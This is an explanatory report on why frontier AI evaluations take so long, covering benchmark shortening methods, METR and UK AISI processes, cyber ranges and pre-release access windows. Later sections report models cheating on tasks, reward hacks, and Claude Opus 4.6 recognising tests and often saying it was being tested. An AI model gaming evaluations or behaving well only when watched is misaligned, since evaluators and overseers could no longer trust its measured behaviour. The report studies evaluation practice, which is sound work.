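A recent test shows a similar delay in practice. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Even if AISI had run all 12 of its attempts at once, it would have waited more than five hours for the first success.

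Evaluators might save time by running several short attempts at the same time instead of one long one. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt at the full budget with ten attempts at a tenth of it, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On FrontierMath, the average success rate was 65% with ten short attempts and 63% with one long one. In principle, an evaluator could get a similar score in about a tenth of the time.

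The shortcut works less well for newer models. The three most recent models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long attempt. Jorgensen and colleagues found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies little between attempts. If a task usually takes about 20 million tokens, ten attempts at 2 million each will probably all fail.

### Faster and more efficient models

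Faster models could shorten these tests. The serial floor is inversely proportional to the speed at which a model writes, so doubling that speed to 160 tokens a second would cut the floor from 7 hours to 3.5. A higher rate limit or cheaper computing would also make it easier to run many long rollouts at once.

Some newer models need fewer tokens for tasks they can solve. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that, between the oldest and newest models tested, the amount of text a model had to write fell by about 75% on cyber tasks, 33% on Terminal-Bench and 19% on SWE-Bench Pro. They found no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the progress came from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. An evaluator could therefore repeat an old cyber test faster with a new model, but would learn less from it as the model approached a perfect score.

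A run that uses fewer tokens isn't always shorter. *DecompGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design algorithms that break large problems into smaller ones, ranked 11 models by time and by tokens used. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.47, where 1 would mean they were identical.

METR's note cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that any fixed level of ability becomes far cheaper over time, but the best available performance continues to require more spending. Cheaper computing also lets attackers use more of it. If a criminal can afford to run a model for 500 million tokens, a test that stops at 50 million may no longer be a good guide to the risk.

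AISI's figures give a rough idea of how quickly speed and efficiency would have to improve. A horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows nearly sixfold in a year. Under the power law, tasks at the new horizon would need about 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens as those at the horizon a year earlier. If evaluators keep testing models on the longest tasks the models can do, faster token generation and agents that use fewer tokens per task would together have to offset that increase each year to keep the longest rollouts from taking more time.

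## Experiments with shortened tests

Evaluators who can't get a faster model or a higher rate limit can still shorten a test by running fewer tasks or stopping rollouts early. How much they can cut depends on how the result will be used. A test with most of its questions removed may still rank models correctly but be a poor guide to whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold.

### Cutting question-and-answer benchmarks

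HELM, a suite of language tests that Stanford University released in 2022, scored each model on about 65,000 examples from 16 core datasets or groups of datasets. Evaluating one model could cost more than $10,000 or take more than 4,000 GPU-hours. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) examined how much of this work was necessary to rank the models. Using a tenth of the examples produced nearly the same order as using the full set. Using one in 400 still sorted the models into the right small groups by rank. Dropping whole datasets made the ranking much less reliable, because a different choice of datasets could easily change which model ranked first.

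The team used this finding to design Flash-HELM, which uses little computing on weak models and more on strong ones. A new model starts with a sample of 20 examples. If it would rank low even after allowing for sampling error, the test stops. Otherwise the sample grows to 50, 200, 1,000 and finally the full set. On seven models not used in the design, Flash-HELM cut computing by a factor of up to 200 and gave nearly the same ranks as the full test. But neighbouring models often swapped places even when the team used every example, and Perlitz and colleagues thought it pointless to discuss which model was best.

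In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate models' full-test scores as well as their ranks. They worked with several benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects. They used the past results of several hundred models to select 100 MMLU questions that could stand in for the rest. Estimates based on those 100 differed from the full score by about 2 percentage points on average. The method also worked when the team selected questions using older models and tested the estimates on the newest quarter of the models.

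A random sample of 100 questions would be less accurate than tinyBenchmarks. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, the sample's estimate would typically differ from the full score by about 4 points. TinyBenchmarks is more precise because it uses data on which questions earlier models got right and wrong.

### How item response theory picks questions

To use those records, Polo and colleagues borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where it supports exams such as the SAT. The theory estimates the ability of each test taker and the properties of each question together, from a table of who answered what correctly. In its one-ability form, the chance that a model with ability θ answers question i correctly is:

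P = 1 / (1 + e^−(αᵢθ − βᵢ))

A higher β means a harder question, and a higher α means the question separates strong models from weak ones more sharply. In tinyBenchmarks, θ and α are lists of numbers, so a question can depend on several abilities.

If every question has discrimination α = 1, the information an answer gives about a model's ability is P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of being right. This is largest, at 0.25, when P is 50%. A model with ability θ = 0 has that chance on a question of difficulty β = 0. On a question with β = 3, its chance is 5% and the information is only 0.045, so an evaluator would need five or six such questions to learn as much as from one with β = 0.

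To estimate a full score, the evaluator runs the new model on the selected questions and finds the θ that best fits its answers. The formula then gives the model's chance of success on each remaining question. The estimated score averages these chances with the real results.

This works only if the same questions are hard for the new model as for earlier ones. Polo and colleagues warn of larger errors when a model fails simple questions but answers complicated ones, or when models' abilities increase rapidly. They recommend regularly updating the questions with data from newer models.

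### Selecting agent tasks of middling difficulty

In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Franck Ndzomga tried a simpler rule on agents, which was to keep only the tasks that earlier agents solved between 30% and 70% of the time. According to item response theory, these tasks should give the most informative results. The rule removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks and cut Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 89 tasks to 39. The rank correlation between the shortened and full tests averaged 0.93 to 0.95.

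Hugging Face puts the saving for agent benchmarks at 2 to 3.5 times, compared with 100 to 200 times for question-and-answer tests. One reason is that agent benchmarks are already small. Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100 tasks, while 100 questions make up less than 1% of MMLU.

Shortened tests also predicted agents' scores less well than their ranks, because an agent's results depend on its scaffold. Ndzomga measured how much of the variation in full scores a shortened test could predict. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, the share fell from 90% for a new agent to 65% when its scaffold was also new. On Online Mind2Web, predicting the average score for every agent would have been more accurate than using the shortened test, although the rank correlation stayed above 0.9.

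In the running example, a 58% cut (the median in Ndzomga's study) would leave 84 tasks and 504 rollouts. If each rollout used 10 million tokens and the rate limit were 1 million a minute, the run would take 3.5 days instead of 8.3. An evaluator with 1,200 machines and no rate limit would save no time, since all the rollouts would run at once with or without the cut, and each would take two hours.

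Five to ten agents also have to complete the full benchmark before an evaluator can use the rule to select tasks with any confidence. Some benchmarks have too few suitable tasks. SciCode, a set of 65 scientific programming problems, had only four. Ndzomga advises against using the method for claims about absolute ability, and recommends running the full benchmark again after a large jump in what models can do.

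### Stopping rollouts early

Removing tasks does not shorten the ones that remain. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead tried to predict how an agent's run would end. They describe an agent that spent 45 steps repairing a software library. It made its only change to the source code, a correct one, at step 23 and spent the remaining steps on further testing. An observer who knew the right fix could have stopped the run about halfway through.

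The team collected more than 21,000 finished rollouts from SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use. It trained two classifiers on partial records of these rollouts, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. The classifiers use signs such as repeated actions, error messages and test results. For SWE-bench, they also compare the agent's work with the known solution. After every step, each classifier estimates the probability of the outcome it was trained to predict. If either probability passes a preset threshold, the harness stops the rollout and records the predicted outcome.

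To test EarlyEval on unfamiliar agents, the team left out one agent at a time, trained the classifiers on the others, and predicted that agent's results. On SWE-bench Verified, with a threshold of 95%, EarlyEval stopped 35% of rollouts early and predicted 95% of their outcomes correctly. This removed 26% of all steps and about 30% of the tokens. Agents' scores changed by 1.1 points on average. The rank correlation across 16 agents was 0.991, and 13 kept the same rank. Lowering the threshold to 75% removed 63% of the steps but changed scores by 4.1 points.

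The classifiers did worse when the scaffold was new. On Terminal-Bench, Shi and colleagues removed from the training data every rollout that used the missing agent's scaffold. At the setting they recommend for that case, only 69% of the runs predicted to succeed actually did, and the saving fell to 18% of steps. On Toolathlon, the success classifier's confidence was almost never high enough to stop a run.

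For the rankings on those two benchmarks, the team therefore used only the failure classifier. Its mistakes can only lower scores, and strong agents can lose more points because they have more successes to lose. In the Terminal-Bench test that excluded the missing agent's model from training, the average agent lost 2 points, while two of the top three lost 3.6 and 4.6. Capping the token budget causes the same kind of error.

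Leaving out one agent at a time is also an easier test than a new release would be, because the training data for most of the agents included stronger ones, while an evaluator with a new frontier model has data only from weaker ones. Shi and colleagues intend EarlyEval for developers who test an agent repeatedly as they improve it, and say that official scores should still come from complete runs.

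EarlyEval saves steps and tokens, but it could save proportionally less run time. Nearly two-thirds of the SWE-bench rollouts ran to the end. If the longest rollout was among them, an evaluator with enough machines to run every rollout at once would have waited just as long.

### Tests that adapt as they run

An adaptive test chooses each question based on the answers so far. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) reports a trial of this approach on a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's 519-question benchmark takes about three hours, and its developers run it often. The researchers fitted their methods to 287 past runs and tested them on the next 287. With 200 questions, the best adaptive method's estimate differed from the full-benchmark score by 1.03 points on average, compared with 1.79 for a random sample.

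The team nevertheless used a fixed set of questions, chosen to cover the whole range of difficulty. Its average error at 200 questions was 1.40 points, slightly higher than the adaptive test's. But the team's system was built to run questions in parallel, and an adaptive test has to wait for each answer before choosing the next question.

With long agent tasks, waiting for each result before choosing the next task could add more time than the shorter test saves. If each rollout in the running example takes two hours, an adaptive test that runs only 50 rollouts one after another would take 100 hours, while the full set of 1,200 would take 24 hours on 100 machines. An evaluator could reduce the wait by choosing tasks in batches, but would then have less information for each choice.

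*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends adaptive testing to answers that can be partly right. Using 2% of the full budget, its method put about seven out of eight pairs of models in the right order. Calibration is another obstacle, because the method saves enough to offset the initial work of calibrating the questions only after roughly 70 model evaluations. None of the HAL benchmarks in Ndzomga's study had results for more than 38 agents.

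*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, an AISI tool that avoids this requirement. It keeps every question eligible and stops sampling once the estimate is precise enough, usually when the range of plausible values for the success rate is less than 5 points wide. In nine trials, each with about 200 questions and ten planned attempts per question, optstop would have removed between 57% and 97% of the attempts and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 points. These trials used exam questions and writing tasks, so they don't show how many attempts the tool would save when testing agents.

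Stopping early is riskiest when success is rare, because the first success may not have happened yet. If the measured success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the range by five before deciding whether to stop. None of the nine trials had a rate that low, so Pilditch tested this safeguard separately.

### From rankings to thresholds

Suppose a rule applies to any model that completes at least 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. A shortened test that lowers every score by 8 points would still rank the models perfectly, but a model that would score 54% on the full test would get 46%, and the rule would not apply to it. EarlyEval's correlation of 0.991 is therefore weak evidence that it would be safe to use at a threshold. She and Lin acknowledge that they did not measure how often their methods would change a release decision.

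Even a shortened test with no bias has sampling error. If an evaluator picks n tasks at random and the model attempts each once, the standard error of its success rate p is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a 50% success rate, the standard error is 5 percentage points for 100 tasks and 1.6 percentage points for 1,000. The last column of the table gives the chance that a model whose true success rate is 55% scores below 50%.

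| Tasks | Standard error (points) | 95% margin of error (points) | Chance of missing a 55% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.9 | ±15.5 | 21% |
| 100 | 5.0 | ±9.8 | 13% |
| 200 | 3.5 | ±6.9 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3.1 | less than 0.1% |

These figures assume that the tasks are independent. *Enough is enough*, a LessWrong post on the diminishing returns to longer benchmarks, points out that real tasks are not. If many tasks need the same trick, a model that knows the trick will pass most of them, so 100 tasks may give no more information than 50 unrelated ones.

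Methods that learn from past models can beat this sampling error, but they may lose that advantage when a new model is stronger than the past ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 of these methods on 19 benchmarks. All depended on the new model resembling the old ones. When the new model was stronger than any in the training data, few methods did better than averaging the results of a random sample. A new method they developed consistently beat that average, but only modestly. They conclude that prediction fails when it is most needed, on new models of unknown ability.

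*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's scores on some benchmarks from its scores on others. For each of the 27 models it was tested on, the only other models in the data were ones released earlier. The typical error was 9.2 points with one real benchmark result from the new model and 2.6 points with ten. Those extra results helped more than adding older models to the data. But an evaluator would still have to run ten benchmarks, and an error of 2.6 points can put a model on the wrong side of a nearby threshold.

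Selecting tasks of medium difficulty has a more specific weakness, because it discards the tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve. This helps when ranking agents, since a task they all fail can't distinguish between them. When Ndzomga kept only the hardest tasks, the rank correlation dropped to 0.64. But in a test for dangerous abilities, a first success on one of those tasks may be the most important result. If two models each solve 60% of the medium-difficulty tasks, but one also solves ten tasks that no earlier model had solved, the filtered test gives them the same score.

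A short test could still be useful as a first stage, as small samples are in Flash-HELM. A model that solves 10 of 100 randomly chosen tasks is very unlikely to have a true success rate of 50%, so the evaluator could stop there. If it solved 45, the evaluator would need to run the full test. Random selection matters because it doesn't depend on which tasks were hard for earlier models. This approach works for a threshold on the average score, but if the concern is one particular attack, the evaluator has to run that attack.

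### The cost of repeated runs

Shortening a test reduces the number of rollouts, but measuring reliability adds more because each task must be repeated. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k attempts. A customer-service agent, for example, should handle the same request correctly every time. According to Hugging Face, success on this benchmark can fall from 60% on one run to 25% when the agent must succeed in all eight runs.

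If every task had the same 60% chance of success, the agent would succeed on all eight attempts for only 1.7% of tasks. The actual figure of 25% implies that the agent solves some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally, a difference that can't be seen from a single run.

A model that succeeds at a dangerous task only once in many attempts may still be a concern, and detecting that ability can take even more runs. If a model succeeds at an attack 5% of the time, an evaluator needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At a 1% success rate, the evaluator needs 299.

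Repeating examples is a poor way to make an average score more precise. With a fixed number of model calls, Perlitz and colleagues got more reliable results by trying many different examples once each than by trying fewer examples with several prompts. An evaluator who wants both a precise average and a good chance of seeing rare successes therefore needs many tasks and many attempts.

One PaperBench evaluation costs about $9,500, so running it eight times would cost more than $75,000 per agent. Selecting tasks of medium difficulty would only partly offset such increases. If it cut costs by its usual factor of 2 to 3.5, running HAL eight times would cost between about $91,000 and $160,000 instead of $320,000, still more than twice the $40,000 cost of a single run.

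## Evaluators' accounts of their own work

The runs for one of METR's time-horizon evaluations should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR describes the steps in the notes that accompany its results. The description shows which steps depend on people, though not how long each one takes.

### From one day to two weeks

Connecting an unreleased model can delay every later step, since staff have to debug an unfamiliar interface before the first trial run. During elicitation they choose a scaffold, which may be a commercial product such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Extra machines can speed up the trial runs, but they don't shorten the wait for someone to work out why a run failed.

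The main batch, which runs each task six times, should take a day. It often takes longer because somebody has to repair the infrastructure or a faulty task before restarting the affected runs.

After the runs finish, staff check whether the model had enough tokens to show what it could do. They also review possible reward hacks, and several reviewers have to decide on any changes to the scores.

This review can take days even if software does most of the reading. In the running example, automated checks flagged 60 of the 1,200 rollouts. If three reviewers each read all 60 transcripts and take half an hour to judge each one, each reviewer needs 30 hours, or about four working days. Dividing the transcripts among them would cut this to ten hours each, but then nobody would catch a colleague's mistake.

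| Step | What machines can speed up | What waits on people |
|---|---|---|
| Access and debugging | very little | setting up controls, fixing the connection |
| Elicitation | the trial runs | diagnosing failures, changing the scaffold |
| Main runs | almost everything | watching for faults |
| Restarts | the repeated runs | finding and repairing the fault |
| Checks for cheating | the first search through the transcripts | judging flagged runs, agreeing on scores |
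| Analysis | the curve fitting | checking the estimate, deciding to publish |

Faster machines would save more time than the one-day figure suggests, because they also shorten every restart. Suppose the human steps take six days and METR has to run the whole one-day batch three times, which makes nine days in total. Doubling the speed of the machines would save a day and a half. If the harness never broke and the tasks never needed repair, METR would save two days. With both improvements, the evaluation would still take six and a half days, unless staff could do some of their work during the runs.

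The one to two weeks also exclude any wait before METR starts an evaluation. METR has limited capacity, gives priority to evaluations that inform assessments of autonomy-related risks, and skips some releases. In the spring and summer of 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. If a model waits a month for available staff, its publication lag will exceed a month even if the evaluation itself is quick.

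METR says it is working to speed up the process. It doesn't appear to have published a shorter figure between August and early December 2026.

### AISI's tiers

The UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, described a similar gap between running tests and reporting on them. The first of its three tiers of testing consisted of automated tests that AISI could complete within a few days, but quality assurance and reporting brought the whole process to one or two weeks.

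If the first tier produced a worrying or surprising result, AISI started the second, which took another one to two weeks. Staff adjusted the elicitation by hand, devised new attacks and read individual transcripts. The third tier took several weeks and involved full expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous behaviour. It sometimes also included studies that compared how well people did a task with and without the model's help.

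Testing could take a week or two for a model that passed the first tier, but could easily take more than a month for one that went through all three in turn, so the system was slowest for the models that caused most concern. AISI acknowledged that it didn't yet know how far a first-tier result could replace a deeper test, or when it would wrongly clear a model. It also described the tiers as an ideal it was still working towards, so these times were partly planned figures.

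METR and AISI are well placed to explain why evaluations take so long, since their staff do the work and can see where it stalls. They agree on the main point, that checking a result can take longer than producing it. But two organisations' experience isn't enough to establish how long evaluations usually take. Both have their own software and experienced staff, and a newer evaluator might need far longer. A developer testing its own model might be quicker because it doesn't have to arrange outside access. Neither account includes a range of times across many evaluations, which would show whether two weeks is typical or fast.

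Evaluators may also have reasons to say little about delays that developers cause. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies provide access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

### METR's 16-hour ceiling

METR's figure of one to two weeks applies when it already has suitable tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results on May 8, 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

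METR had enlarged its task set only in January. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the set grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. With the larger set, the upper end of the confidence interval (the range of plausible values) for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The improvement lasted about three weeks. On February 20, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra wrote that the tasks were nearly saturated, meaning the model could do almost all of them.

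Tasks that a model solves about half the time are the most useful for estimating its time horizon. When a model solves most of the longest tasks available, METR has to extend the curve beyond its data. Suppose, to simplify, that all 31 long tasks take a person eight hours, and that each doubling of task length halves the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures). The horizon is then eight hours multiplied by the odds. A model that solves 25 of the 31 tasks has a horizon of 33 hours. Solving 28 would give a horizon of 75 hours, and solving 22 would give 20 hours.

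Three tasks can therefore more than double the estimate. Careful review matters most when a model is near the ceiling, because a few undetected reward hacks or broken tasks would change the result as much as a real improvement in the model would.

The test is less precise than its total of 228 tasks suggests. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post from April 2026, points out that 82 of them take a person less than four minutes. Opus 4.6 succeeded on those 98% of the time, so they provided almost no evidence of whether its time horizon was 10 hours or 50. Many tasks are also related. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts about 80 separate task families.

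### Building harder tests

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, and that METR would have to build new ones. The 73 tasks METR had added in January came from HCAST, an existing collection of software tasks, and had since passed METR's quality checks.

METR also repaired or discarded nearly a third of its existing tasks, after already using the set to test dozens of models. It removed 15 of the original 170 and changed the definitions of another 40, generally because a description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors.

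A new task also needs a human baseline, the time a person takes to do it. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. In a note published by METR, a researcher who helped to develop the time-horizon method called building tasks and collecting baselines "super expensive" and said the team had done as little of both as it could while still getting a sound result. One reply to the April forum post put the work on the still-incomplete baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench at several researcher-years.

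Longer tasks make this worse. To get three successful attempts at each of 31 eight-hour tasks, an evaluator would need at least 744 hours of expert work, or about four and a half months for one person. At 40 hours per task, the total would be 3,720 hours, or nearly two years. Several experts could work at once, but each attempt would still take one of them a full working week, and some attempts would fail. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do, so preparing the test takes much longer than running it.

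By January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. Estimates save months, but they make it harder to say whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to see how much the human times matter. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Rough human times may therefore be good enough for tracking the trend, but a rule for models with horizons above 20 hours would need better ones.

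When METR changes its tasks, it has to retest older models to keep the trend comparable. In January it retested only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some had never been close to the frontier. METR also moved from its own harness, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect, and compared the two to check whether the move had distorted the results. Two of the five models in the main comparison, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with Vivaria.

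A harder test can be out of date before it is finished. METR and the research group Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rewrite existing software from scratch. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a 16,000-line bioinformatics program that Epoch thought would take a human engineer weeks. In a reply to the forum post, a METR researcher said that models seemed to have partly saturated the benchmark during its development, and that money wasn't the only obstacle to making long tasks.

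METR added longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published on November 20, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks would take people far longer than anything in the original set, and others are more open-ended. The additions should help METR measure stronger models, but they probably won't make evaluations faster, because longer and less clearly defined tasks take more time to run and grade.

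One of the new tasks asked models to design evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. AI can already write much of the code for a test, so the hard part may be deciding what is worth measuring. Until models get better at that, the supply of new tests will depend on a fairly small number of people.

Some tests also require expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said a responsible version would mean buying information about such flaws, known as zero-days, for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. The flaws would also become much less useful for testing once published, because later models could learn about them in training.

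One AI company dismissed the problem and told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet. This might remove the cost of buying flaws, but it could also mean letting the model search for weaknesses in other people's systems.

### The UK's cyber ranges

AISI has had to replace its cyber tests for the same reason. It used to rely heavily on capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. The institute explained in a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, that it was moving to cyber ranges because those challenges were limited. A range is a simulated network where an agent must carry out a whole attack, moving from one machine to the next.

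In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete *The Last Ones*, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest is Zero Energy, the network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into in every completed run. It has stronger security controls than *The Last Ones* and no deliberately planted way in.

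*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Zero Energy cyber range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it in four days, from November 10 to 13, and the model succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 12, and *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

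Because a range takes five months to build, AISI has to design it for models that don't exist yet. If models beat each new range after two and a half months, AISI would need two teams building at the same time to keep one unbeaten range available. Each range would also have to be harder than the last, which could make it slower to build.

Zero Energy is still useful for comparing models. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so the range separates it from the two newer models. Success rates don't distinguish those two, but speed and cost do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators can therefore learn more from a test that models have already beaten if they record the time and money each run takes.

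The result is also a limited guide to real attacks, because the range had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Correcting such an error and repeating the test takes time even when the range is ready. Half of GPT-6 Astra's runs would take more than 42 hours, so AISI would have to wait about two days or longer even if it started them all at once.

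AISI published its findings on December 1, 18 days after its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ended and about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. OpenAI may have seen the results earlier, but the public waited much longer for the report than AISI had spent running the tests.

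## The record of access periods and release dates

METR's time-horizon evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, and the first tier of AISI's testing took about as long. Whether such results can affect a release depends on how early the developer gives testers access. Nobody keeps a complete public record of access dates. They are scattered across evaluators' reports and system cards, in which developers describe a new model and how they tested it. miclchen's compilation collects entries with a stated or approximate duration, up to April 2026, and METR's later reports add a few more.

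### Access windows from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, OpenAI gave METR access to the smaller o1-mini on August 28 and to o1-preview on September 3. METR finished testing both on September 9, six days after receiving o1-preview and three days before launch. Small changes to the scaffold raised the models' scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so METR couldn't confidently set an upper limit on what the models could do.

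The best-documented case of a longer access period is GPT-5, which METR could first use four weeks before release. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that OpenAI had given outside evaluators much more access than usual. She said this access and better testing methods had made the evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones.

In 2026, Anthropic gave METR ten business days with each of two models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. METR (2026) ran a small number of evaluations on Mythos 5.1 and tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks, compared with the 228 tasks in its time-horizon set.

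The table also includes tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. The rows up to GPT-5.5 are based on miclchen's compilation.

| Model | Released | Tester | Reported time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | first access to end of testing |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about 1 week | most of the work |
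| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | access to an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | the work |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | the work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | first access to release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | the work |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | testing |
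| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | US CAISI | 1 week | access window |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US CAISI | 1 week | access window |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | testing of two checkpoints |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | access |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | access |
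| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | UK AISI | 4 days | runs on one cyber range |

These figures are hard to compare because some are days of access and others are days of work. The two figures for o3 and o4-mini may agree, since OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR gives three weeks, which is 15 working days.

Even so, ten of the 15 rows show eight days or less. A two-week evaluation would have fitted into only the other five.

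Some testers told Axios that their time had shrunk from weeks to days, but the table doesn't establish a general trend. METR's reported times grew from about a week in early 2025 to two or three weeks later that year, and were two weeks in September 2026. AISI's fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6. From the dates of the whole programme, miclchen inferred that outside experts had versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before launch in 2024, but individual experts may have had much less time.

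Many models are missing from the table because nobody published how long the testers had. METR (2026), for example, lists the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI provided, but not the length of access. METR estimated that the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. An outsider can't tell whether a longer access period would have helped resolve this difference. Developers may also be more willing to publish access periods that look generous, which would make the table too favourable to them.

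### The testing of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026. AISI, CAISI and Apollo Research tested it beforehand, and some of their results supported stronger conclusions than others.

According to Anthropic's system card, AISI spent three working days testing whether an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research when a developer used it internally, and found no case of this. The model refused to help with 26% of safety research tasks, compared with about 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. It mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, down from about 11%.

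AISI made these comparisons in three days, probably because it already had a suitable set of tasks. But it warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and had looked only at the risk of research sabotage. Opus 4.6 was also better than its predecessors at recognising a test. When AISI showed it a test and a real conversation, it picked out the test 80% of the time. A model that can do this might behave well only when it detects a test.

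CAISI had one week to assess Opus 4.6's cyber abilities. Working with other parts of the US government, it gave the model hundreds of challenges and had it help human experts with real tasks. The work uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities in open- and closed-source software, which CAISI planned to report to the software's maintainers.

A week was therefore enough to show that the model could help find real flaws. Showing that a model lacks an ability takes longer, because the tester has to rule out the possibility that it failed because of poor elicitation or too few tokens. Anthropic says CAISI used tens of millions of tokens. If that was the total, it was about as much as AISI's later studies allowed for a single attempt at one task, so CAISI could not have seen much of what the model might do in long runs.

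Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and other signs of misalignment, received its first checkpoint on Saturday, January 24, 12 days before release, and another on Monday, January 26. According to miclchen, Apollo indicated that its actual testing window was shorter than 12 days.

Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment. However, the model often said that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere. Apollo thought that learning much more would require substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It decided not to give a formal assessment. In a summary written with Anthropic, Apollo said the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

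A few extra days might not have helped Apollo, though a longer extension would have. It had no ready method for testing a model that recognised its tests so often, and would have had to develop one before it could start measuring. Other testers may have faced the problem to different degrees. AISI found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than earlier models did, while Apollo found that it did so often. The difference may be due to the scenarios or checkpoints they used.

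Anthropic ran short of time too. It skipped three of the 40 tasks in Cybench, citing "infrastructural and timing constraints".

### Voluntary access and shared connections

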